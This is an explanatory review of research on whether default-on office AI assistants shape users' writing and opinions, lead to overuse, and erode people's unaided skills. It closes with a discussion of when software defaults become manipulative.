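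Readers who did not know about the AI rated the AI-assisted writers as more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale) and more extreme (by 4.5 points). They also rated these writers as more alike. The distortions were about half as large when the AI had only reworked the writer's own paragraph as when it had started from only a rating of the writer's opinion.

Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them about it changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. Röttger and colleagues then had software choose, from several drafts, the one likely to misrepresent the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that tunes its assistant to get more of its text accepted therefore has a reason to leave the exaggeration in.

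These experiments show that ordinary assistants change what people write and how readers see the writers. They did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed, and the best evidence of that still comes from studies of deliberately slanted models.

### Who asks, and how long it lasts

People differ widely in how much AI help they take when they can choose. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Twelve refused to let it write any of their essay. Among those who relied on it heavily, neutral essays were nearly 70% more common. The chatbot may have caused this, but people with no firm view may also have been more willing to let it write for them.

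People who ask for a draft often keep it. Fortune (2026) reports an internal Google figure that 70% of business customers who used "Help Me Write" took its suggestion. These customers wanted help and presumably knew roughly what they meant to say. In the opinion experiments, researchers assigned suggestions at random, so some went to people who would never have switched them on. The experiments are therefore a good guide to an opt-out feature, but they can't show whether the same people would be less easily swayed if they had to ask for suggestions.

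These studies also don't show how long a shift lasts. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that research on AI-assisted writing usually covers single sessions or limited samples. Within a session, one kind of message suggestion in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) also changed the tone of messages that people wrote themselves. Over months of office work, such effects might build up, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions.

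### Control over sentences and control over subjects

The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything. They did have control over each sentence, but they didn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. People whose assistant was critical of social media wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people whose assistant favoured it wrote more about global connections, even in the passages they typed themselves. One participant had planned to concentrate on the benefits of social media but accepted the assistant's criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

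This is the gap between feeling in control and acting on reasons one would endorse. That participant may have finished with a better-informed view, but a writer who mistakes a suggested idea for her own has no reason to ask where it came from. Colleagues and newspapers also influence what people think, though a newspaper reader knows that someone else wrote the article and can allow for its slant.

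AI suggestions can change what people write and think even if they don't depend on the assistant. A manager might use inline suggestions once, for a memo on remote working, and make a harsher case than she had intended. She could turn the assistant off the next morning and write just as well without it, but her staff would already have the memo, and she might have come to agree with it.

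## Does being given AI help lead people to use more of it later?

The third step in the argument against default assistants is that people who have been given AI help later use it even where it gains them nothing. A manager who saved an hour by letting an assistant write a memo may sensibly be quicker to use it for the next one, but she may also start using it for two-line replies that she could have typed faster herself. To test this, researchers have to give the help to some people and not others, let everyone choose freely afterwards, and measure how much the help benefits them.

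### Sums, synonyms and thank-you notes

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with a total of 2,691 American adults. The researchers wrote 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding another word for "enjoy" and thanking someone for coming to a birthday party. Half were easy and half were harder versions, for instance adding seven numbers instead of two. A person working alone could do any of them in under five minutes.

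In the first study, 498 people each did four tasks on a page with an optional chatbot below the answer box. A separate sample only read the tasks and said whether they would rather do them alone or with AI. This second group wanted AI for 33% of tasks, but the people who did the tasks used it for 47%. For the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. Almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% of those who had to find one used it.

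Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But people doing the tasks had a chatbot in front of them, while those stating a preference had only a description of the task, so the chatbot's visibility may explain some of the 14-point gap. One participant in a later study said, "I used AI because it was there."

The second study measured how much the AI helped. In one sample, 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks either with AI or alone.

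| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort, out of 7 | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort, out of 7 | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People accurately judged their speed without AI but expected working with AI to take half as long as it actually did. The saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and on the easy tasks AI made people ten seconds slower.

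However, AI did make the work feel easier, so someone who spends ten extra seconds to avoid doing a sum hasn't necessarily made a bad choice. Yu and colleagues stress that AI often saves neither time nor effort, and in the first study people who worked alone reported slightly less effort than those who used AI. But participants in that study chose whether to use AI, and those who found a task hard may have been more likely to use it. The second study avoided this problem by assigning AI use at random, and it found that AI reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks.

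### Two tasks with AI, then a free choice

The third study, with 592 people, tested whether using AI leads people to use it more later. Two groups first had to do two tasks with AI, one group getting easy tasks and the other harder ones. Two more groups did the same tasks without AI. A control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

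People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. This gap seems to have arisen because using AI encouraged people to use it again, rather than because working alone put them off by reminding them how easy the tasks were. Both groups that had started with AI used it more than the control group did, while both groups that had started alone used it about as much. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of choosing AI were about 2.4 times the control group's after two harder tasks with AI, and about 3.8 times after two easy ones.

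The difference between those two figures could be due to chance. But it is the opposite of what we would expect if participants were simply learning where AI is useful, because five of the six tasks on which AI had saved time in the second study were harder ones.

Being told to work alone made no difference to how much people used AI later. This makes it less likely that people who had to use AI took the instruction as a sign that the researchers approved of it, much as employees may read a default as advice. If they had, an instruction to work alone should have suggested disapproval and reduced later use.

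This is the most direct test of the third link so far. The researchers randomly assigned who was exposed to AI, let everyone choose afterwards whether to use it, and had timed the same kinds of task with and without it. The search-engine experiment also exposed people to Bing at random and then let some of them choose, but timing tasks can't settle whether Bing was worth staying with.

The test has limits. The free choice came minutes after the exposure, and Yu and colleagues accept that inertia may explain the result. One participant gave as a reason that they were "already using the chatbot", which sounds more like inertia than a lasting change. The participants were also doing paid surveys and had little reason to care whether their review of a water bottle was good. And they had to use AI at first, whereas an office worker can ignore an assistant that is on by default.

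For office software, the most important detail is that people used the AI through a chat window. They spent an average of 48.7 seconds composing or pasting their request and 37.6 seconds dealing with the answer. A button that drafts a reply to the email on the screen would remove most of the time spent on the request. If it removed all of it, the tasks would take about 38 seconds with AI, slightly less than the 43 that people had predicted. That prediction was far too low for a chat window but might be about right for a button. An embedded assistant could therefore lead people to use more AI later, because it is so easy to use again, but less of that use would be wasteful.

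### Emotional support that people had not chosen

An experiment published in August 2026 tested what happens when people are given an AI they had not asked for. It involved personal conversations rather than tasks like drafting a report, and the comfort of talking about a bad week is hard to compare with minutes saved.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them a partner at random regardless of their choice. After five minutes of messaging, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The assigned partner also affected this preference among people who had originally wanted a human.

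Most of the gap in Shi and colleagues' experiment arose because people who talked to a stranger became less likely to prefer an AI. The share of them preferring AI fell from 62% to 45.5%, and they had found the stranger less judgemental than they expected. Among people who talked to the AI, the share rose by only two or three points, from about 68%. In Yu and colleagues' study, by contrast, using AI changed later choices and working without it did not. If office life is more like Shi and colleagues' experiment, an employee who takes every question to an assistant may miss the conversations that would have made her happier to ask a colleague.

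Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose 11.6 points among people asked to discuss personal topics and 9.5 points among those who could discuss anything, but fell 1.2 points among those who kept to impersonal topics. A month of daily impersonal conversations therefore didn't make people more likely to choose AI for personal ones. By analogy, automatic meeting summaries might lead people to want more summaries without making them more likely to have AI write their performance reviews.

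The study measured what people said they would prefer but did not track what they later did. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished and met the conditions for inclusion, and those who disliked talking to ChatGPT every day were presumably more likely to drop out.

### Copilot at work

In a field experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the share of workers using the assistant fell after their employers provided it, which suggests that exposure does not reliably lead to more use. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received a Copilot licence and could use it as they liked.

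In the first weeks, 55% of those with a licence used Copilot at least once a week. By the last two months, the figure had settled at around 37%. One in ten never tried it, and only 1.6% used it every week. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary of the paper's 2026 revision, reports that 80% used Copilot at least once in the second half of the trial, so many of them must have been occasional users.

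This doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues' result. The workers had real jobs and six months to learn where Copilot wasn't worth using, and any carry-over from early use may have faded or kept the decline from going further. We can't tell from the trial whether either happened, because it assigned access at random but let workers choose how much to use Copilot early on. The trial also took place in Copilot's first year, when the product was weaker and few colleagues had it.

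Employers seem to have made a large difference. The average worker used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. The firm someone worked for explained about 26% of the variation in use, while the time they had previously spent on emails, meetings and documents explained about 12%. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management account for some of the difference between firms. A worker's later use may therefore depend more on what her manager says about Copilot than on her own impression of it in the first week.

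The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 employees in 12 organisations. One of these, the Department for Work and Pensions, looked more closely at its own staff in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Of 3,549 licence holders, 1,716 answered a survey, and most of them used Copilot daily or weekly. Half remembered having been extremely interested in getting a licence, while 77% were extremely interested in keeping it.

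Ninety percent of respondents said that Copilot saved them time, so many probably wanted to keep it because they found it useful. But people also dislike losing what they already have, and that alone could raise interest in an extension. The respondents were also enthusiastic from the start, because they had volunteered for licences or colleagues had nominated them.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of giving people AI they didn't ask for. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff it picked at random. Among those who returned a diary of their use, the randomly picked staff were about as satisfied as the volunteers, although only 32% of all licence holders returned one. Overall, 72% were satisfied, but the department found no evidence that they got more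 done. Use was also light, averaging 1.14 Copilot actions per person per working day, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

The department also asked whether people had done a task only because they had Copilot. If they had, it counted all the time spent on the task as lost, such as ten minutes generating a picture for a slide that would otherwise have had none. This rule is harsh, because the picture might have improved the presentation. But few workplace evaluations cover such tasks at all, and they are where people are most likely to use an assistant more than it benefits them.

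### What the 3.3% figure means

In January 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers had paid for 15 million Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, about 3.3% of the more than 450 million business subscriptions to its office software. The Next Web's *Only 3.3 per cent of users pay for Copilot* took the figure as a sign that most users either do not find Copilot useful enough to pay for or would rather avoid it.

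The 3.3% figure is weaker evidence about users than it appears, because employers buy these seats. Workers who want a licence usually have to wait for their employer to buy one, and those who have one may never use it. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) points out that the count also leaves out people who use Copilot Chat, the version included with an ordinary subscription. Microsoft puts their number at "multiples more" than the paid seats, and they are the users most relevant to a question about defaults.

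It is also out of date. By July, Microsoft (2026) had sold more than 30 million seats, between 6% and 7% of January's total subscriptions. A single employer can decide for hundreds of thousands of people. EY, an accounting firm, gave 400,000 employees a package that includes Copilot, and NHS England is providing it to 505,000 staff. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft gave no new count of users but said daily users had risen more than fivefold in a year.

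Low sales of paid Copilot are still evidence against a strong version of the charge, that trying the assistant is enough to make people unable to do without it. Businesses could buy Copilot from November 2023, and many of their employees had access to a free version. But by January 2026, most employers had not found the paid version worth up to $30 per user per month. Greg DeMichillie, an analyst Foley quotes, concluded that Office gives Microsoft little advantage in getting people to pay for AI.

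A weaker version of the charge could still be true. Keeping a free assistant that is already switched on takes no money and no decision, so people could refuse to pay for more AI and still use the free assistant far too much. The figures are also averages. A company's invoices would look the same whether 5% of its employees could no longer work without Copilot or had just found it a good tool.

### Learning, habit and misjudgement

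Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that Copilot was becoming "a true daily habit". The average number of conversations per user had doubled in a year. Use may rise like this because people are *learning* that the tool is good. It may also rise through *habit* in the stricter sense, where someone opens the assistant because she has just opened her inbox, without considering whether it will help. Or it may rise through *misjudgement*, where she does consider this but overestimates how much the assistant saves her.

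Whether workers have grounds for complaint depends on why they use more AI. A worker who has learned that a tool is good has gained from the exposure, while one who misjudges its benefit has reason to change her behaviour once she sees accurate figures. Habits are harder to assess, because a habit of using something helpful saves deciding each time.

These explanations predict different things.

| Observation | Learning | Habit | Misjudgement |
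|---|---|---|---|
| Where use grows | On tasks where the assistant helps | Wherever the usual cue appears | On tasks where people expect help, whether or not they get it |
| If the button moves to another menu | Use dips briefly | Use drops and may stay down | Use dips briefly |
| If people see how long they take with and without AI | Use hardly changes | Use hardly changes | Use falls on tasks with no saving |

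Click records can't fill in this table because they don't measure how much the assistant helped. To find that out, an employer would have to withhold the assistant at random on some occasions and compare the time and quality of the work with and without it. It would also have to ask people how much they thought they were saving, then show some of them the real figures and see who changed their use. Asking people after some weeks whether they want to keep the assistant on would also provide useful evidence, if they could see those figures when they chose.

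In Yu and colleagues' study, people who had started with AI were less likely to agree that the later tasks were faster to do alone, which suggests misjudgement. But the researchers asked about this after the last task, so some participants may have been justifying what they had just done. The timer was also hidden, and each person did each task only once, so someone who had asked AI for 27 plus 56 never found out how long the sum would have taken her alone. Showing half the participants a clock would be an easy way to separate misjudgement from momentum.

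Learning fits some of the other results better. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who had wanted a human but got an AI came away with a much higher opinion of AI support. The fall from 55% to 37% in Dillon and colleagues' trial also looks like learning, with some workers finding that Copilot was not much use to them.

Microsoft's figures are compatible with all three explanations and with a fourth, that Copilot has improved. The company reported in July that satisfaction scores had doubled in nine months and that it had cut Copilot's response time by 25% in one quarter. People might use a better tool more often even if they had not changed. Microsoft also reported that new customers now take days rather than months to get more than 80% of their users active each month. A few days is little time for hundreds of people to learn how useful a tool is, so this early use probably comes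 more from curiosity, a prominent button, a manager's encouragement or experience with other chatbots.

Microsoft already treats use as a sign of preference in some of its software. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to use a policy that removes the Copilot app from employees' Windows 11 computers. According to The Next Web, the policy leaves the app in place if the employee has opened it in the past 28 days, so a single accidental click is enough to keep it installed.

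## What happens to people's own ability when the help is taken away?

The last step in the argument against default assistants is that people become less able to do the work without them. If people keep that ability, opening an assistant more often does no lasting harm. Almost anyone does worse just after losing an assistant than just before, so the useful comparison is between people who lost one and people who worked alone from the start.

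### Fractions without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some worked alone, and the others had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given the model the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

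People who had lost the AI solved 57% of these problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. They also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on results, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

The real effect is probably smaller than the 17-point gap. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

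In a second trial, with 667 people, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared and dropping those who got none right. They also gave the people working alone a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, and removed it when they removed the AI. The gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the others skipped 7%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

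Six points is the better of the two estimates. Memory may explain some of it, because one of the three test problems was identical to an earlier one, and people who had solved that problem themselves were presumably more likely to remember how.

The third trial tested reading. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other, as in the SAT, an American university entrance exam. People who had AI for the first five questions solved 76% of the next three on their own, compared with 89% for people who never had it. The AI group skipped 8% of those three questions, compared with 1% for the other group. Exclusions were again slightly uneven between the groups, but when the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to match the numbers, that group still scored 11 percentage points lower.

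All three trials found that people did worse after losing access to AI. The evidence that they gave up sooner is weaker because it comes from the biased first trial and the small third one.

At the end of the second trial, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
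| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no AI) | – | 77% | 7% |

The results suggest that asking for answers did harm and asking for hints didn't, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed to begin with. In the third row, people who had the AI but ignored it scored 12 points higher than the control group, although neither group got any help. An unused chatbot can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably already more able or more determined. Those who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined, even though all the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start.

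Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for people giving up. People who have seen AI solve problems in seconds may find working without it slow, and people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they can. The first explanation would also help explain why people who have used AI choose it again. The trials did not test either explanation. Participants also took the final test immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, so the effect might not last until the next day.

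Longer studies are rarer and harder to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed students on a commercial maths platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release and found that AI reduced both the time they spent on problems and how much they learned. AI use was not randomly assigned, so the study relies on differences in how easily AI could solve each problem and whether students were supervised. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of the shorter experiments and concludes that they do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

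### Learning a new library

Workers have to learn new skills as well as use ones they already have. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

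The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without AI. Anthropic, where both researchers did the work, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap than the point difference. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. People without AI had more practice at this because they had run into more errors and had to fix them. Programmers use debugging to catch an assistant's mistakes, so someone who learns a library with AI may be less able to check what the AI writes.

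Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Four people had the AI do all the coding. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two had the AI write the code but then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%. Four who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code scored lowest, at 24%, and took 31 minutes. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach.

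Some participants spent several minutes writing one question, and the researchers think this may have helped them learn. The researchers expect people to learn less with autocomplete and AI agents, which need no such questions, than with a chat assistant. They didn't test this, but if they are right, a button that drafts a reply without a typed request gives workers less reason to think about what they want to write.

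### Doctors who lost their AI

Experienced professionals have more skill to lose, and the best evidence about them comes from colonoscopy. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before and three months after the clinics introduced it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures done before the introduction and 22.4% of those done after.

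This was an observational study, so the season, an existing trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. After the AI became available, the doctors used it for only some patients, and the patients they examined without it may have been different.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group did measurably better or worse afterwards than before.

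For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, so a loss that large seems unlikely in Norway, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The less experienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice, which might have made them better without AI, so they could have lost some ability even though their score did not change.

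Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after people stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. This is more reassuring for someone who gives up an assistant than for someone who keeps one. A worker whose assistant is on by default works without it only occasionally, perhaps when a client asks her a question in person, so her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

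Programmers in Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT when the country banned it in 2023. *AI and jobs* (2025) summarises Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of 36,000 GitHub users. Without ChatGPT, less experienced users worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced users became slightly slower at routine tasks. The less experienced users had apparently relied too much on ChatGPT, but they weren't dependent on it. Today's models write much better code, so losing one might now make an inexperienced programmer's work worse.

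### Hints in place of answers

In Liu and colleagues' trials, people chose whether to ask for hints or answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a school experiment with about 1,000 students in which the researchers controlled the kind of help available. While practising maths, one group had ordinary access to GPT-4, another had GPT Tutor, and a third had no AI. GPT Tutor was a version with safeguards that steered students towards hints rather than answers.

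Students with unrestricted access to AI did 48% better in practice than the group without it, but 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. Many had used it as a "crutch", as Bastani and colleagues put it. The tutor's safeguards largely removed this loss. This is much better evidence that the form of help matters, although students who used the tutor seem to have ended up about where they would have been without AI.

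AI help can also improve people's own ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment on recommending exercises in which contrastive explanations improved people's later unaided choices more than one-sided explanations did. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the AI's choice is better than the one the person would probably have made, so it addresses their particular mistake. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, maths help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for no help. That help included worked solutions, so people can still learn when they are shown an answer if the steps come with it.

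Less help is not always better for learning, either. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 132 people used logical clues to put six objects in order. For a small penalty, some could have a simulated AI reveal the positions of three objects, and others could have it reveal one. People who got three positions did better while they had the help, and afterwards did about as well as people who had never had any. Those who got one position did no better at the time and somewhat worse later (p = 0.08). Perhaps a single position saves too little work to be useful and, unlike a tutor's hint, doesn't explain anything.

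The more generous help may also have affected strong and weak participants differently. Among those who started out strong, people who had this help later placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.82 for people without AI. Among those who started out weak, people who had the help placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 without AI. The weaker participants tended to ask for help earlier and more often, so a tool that does no harm on average might still widen the gap between colleagues.

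Designers can also make people think before they see an answer. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote a hint for someone whose program was incorrect. Some saw a GPT-generated hint from the start, while others had to write their own first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The second group spent longer on the exercise and averaged 5.67 on one learning measure, compared with 4.75 for the first group. The groups scored almost the same on another measure, and with only 15 and 20 students, they were too small to support a firm conclusion.

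An office assistant could work the same way, by asking a manager for the main point of her memo before offering a draft. This might annoy people who only want to send the memo. In the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, about a third of the people whose chatbot asked reflective questions dropped out. But in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), an assistant that gave guided hints improved learning by 45% compared with an ordinary one, and people did not report a heavier workload.

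These experiments often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which feature protected learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, in which everyone uses the same model but gets either answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts. Even if hints protect learning best, they won't suit every task, since a worker who will never need to write another spreadsheet formula is better off being given the formula.

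### Dependence in other people

Few workers take part in such an experiment, so researchers also ask people whether they feel dependent. People may answer differently about themselves than about others. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers at Brazilian companies. Nearly all said that AI creates dependence, but nearly all denied that they had become dependent. One described colleagues as "hostage to a prompt" but said that he used AI to explain things and to learn.

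Two people did not fit this pattern. One was afraid of feeling lost in more complex situations. The other said that even having to give up Claude and use only GPT "would wreck me".

The rest of the participants may have been right about themselves. Most said they used AI only where they could check the result, and some deliberately practised without it. But in a financial project, one let AI write a business rule he hadn't mastered. He learned from the client that it contained an error, and his team had to undo the work. The researchers found most participants through personal contacts and LinkedIn, so the interviews can't show how common denial is. If most junior developers would give the same answers, though, many must be wrong about either themselves or their colleagues.

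Young Americans seem readier to call themselves dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of the 290 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 25 did so. Yet these 74 tended to disagree with statements researchers use to measure AI dependence, such as being unable to bear losing access. They used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length didn't distinguish the two groups. For them, dependence meant turning to the chatbot first for almost anything and feeling their abilities weaken. One programmer felt their coding getting worse because they now spent more time reviewing code than writing it.

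Other developers describe gaining abilities. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9% of whom described doing work that had previously been beyond them. They were asked what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, which invites positive answers, and their employer sells Copilot. Still, a developer can learn a new programming language with AI while losing skill in an old one, so both kinds of account may be true of the same person.

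People can feel that their skills are fading when they aren't, and people who feel fine may not have tried working without AI lately. Watching what they do when asked to stop using it can reveal more. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did despite clearer instructions. These were online workers doing paid tasks, so a wish to finish quickly explains this at least as well as dependence does.

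### From having AI to having it by default

None of these experiments compared an assistant that was on by default with one that was off by default. Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin compared people who had AI with people who had none, and encouraged or prompted the first group to use it. The Norwegian doctors had to switch on their system themselves. The experiments therefore show how much ability people could lose if a default raised their use of AI, but they don't measure the loss from any particular default.

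The participants are also often unrepresentative. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly cover students and novices, whereas usage data mostly come from skilled workers and don't record what anyone is learning. An experienced accountant may have little left to learn from writing routine emails, while a trainee may be learning the job by writing them, so the same default could harm the trainee but not the accountant.

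*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem et al., 2026) came closer to testing a default, because it varied the price of help as well as its availability. The 124 participants ordered objects in the same kind of puzzle. A correct solution earned a point, worth 15 cents. Asking the simulated AI to reveal one position cost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, a difference of just over one cent per request.

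People who could get help more easily asked for it 6.67 times on average, compared with 3.33 for those who found it harder to get. After the help was removed, the group with easier access took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 seconds for the other group and 92 for people who had never had help. They were no less accurate. The difference in requests is only weakly significant (one-sided p < 0.10), so the finding needs repeating, but it suggests that a small change in how easy help is to get can affect how well people later work alone. How long people worked before asking predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. A default that shows a draft before users have typed anything would leave them no time to work on their own first.

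A rough calculation suggests that turning on an AI assistant by default could lower employees' average unaided performance by a little under two percentage points. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, having AI available lowered the group's unaided performance by six percentage points, and 88% of its members said they had used it. If only the users got worse, they lost an average of about 6.8 points each. In Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis, defaults increased uptake by an average of 27 points. If a default raised the share of employees using an assistant by the same amount, the average loss across all employees would be 0.27 × 6.8, or about 1.8 points.

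That figure holds only if office work resembles solving fraction problems and fifteen minutes of AI use does as much harm as a year of it. The people who use an assistant because it is on by default must also be like the people in the trial. They might lose less ability, because they ignore most of what the assistant offers, or more, if they accept whatever it suggests.

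## Where is the line between a helpful default and manipulation?

Microsoft has to ship Word with Copilot either on or off, and either setting is a default. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this point about choice architecture in general in *Nudge* (2008), using the example of a cafeteria, which has to put some dish first in the line. Setting a default therefore can't be wrong in itself, so a critic has to object to the particular setting or to how the maker makes it hard to change.

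This argument justifies fewer design choices than software makers might like. An assistant must start either on or off, but no program has to float a button over a spreadsheet or ask again after someone has said no. And although software makers must choose some default setting, not every choice is acceptable. A doctor has to list treatments in some order, but it would be wrong for her to rank them by the commission she earns.

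### Three cases

Philosophers and economists disagree about what makes steering manipulative, and their tests are easiest to compare on the same cases.

1. *The button.* A word processor has an assistant button in its toolbar. Nothing happens until someone clicks it, and anyone can hide it.
2. *The returning assistant.* A panel offering help opens beside each new document. The user closes it, and the next day it opens again.
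3. *The hidden plan.* When a subscription comes up for renewal, the screen offers a dearer plan with AI or cancellation. The old plan, without AI and at the old price, is still available, but it appears only after the customer has clicked "cancel".

All three resemble examples in real software: the Copilot button, the "maybe later" prompts that Beignon and colleagues collected, and Microsoft's "Classic" subscription, which people can find only by starting to cancel their existing plan.

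### Four tests

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should make people better off, as judged by themselves. The last phrase is meant to stop designers from imposing their own idea of what is good. The button probably passes, since people who like the assistant will find it and the rest lose a little space in the toolbar. The returning assistant is harder to judge. Some people who give in on the fifth day will be glad they did, and others will just be tired of closing the panel. The hidden plan makes a customer worse off if she would have chosen it, but not if she would have paid for AI anyway. It may not harm even someone who pays by mistake and then finds the assistant worth the money.

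Thaler and Sunstein add a second test, the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Under it, a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens, and they recommend the same rule to companies. A maker could easily defend the button but could hardly defend hiding the plan, because describing the screen to customers would reveal the plan. Whether a maker could defend the returning assistant depends largely on the wording. "We keep asking until you agree" sounds bad, while "we remind people because many close the panel without reading it" sounds reasonable and may be true.

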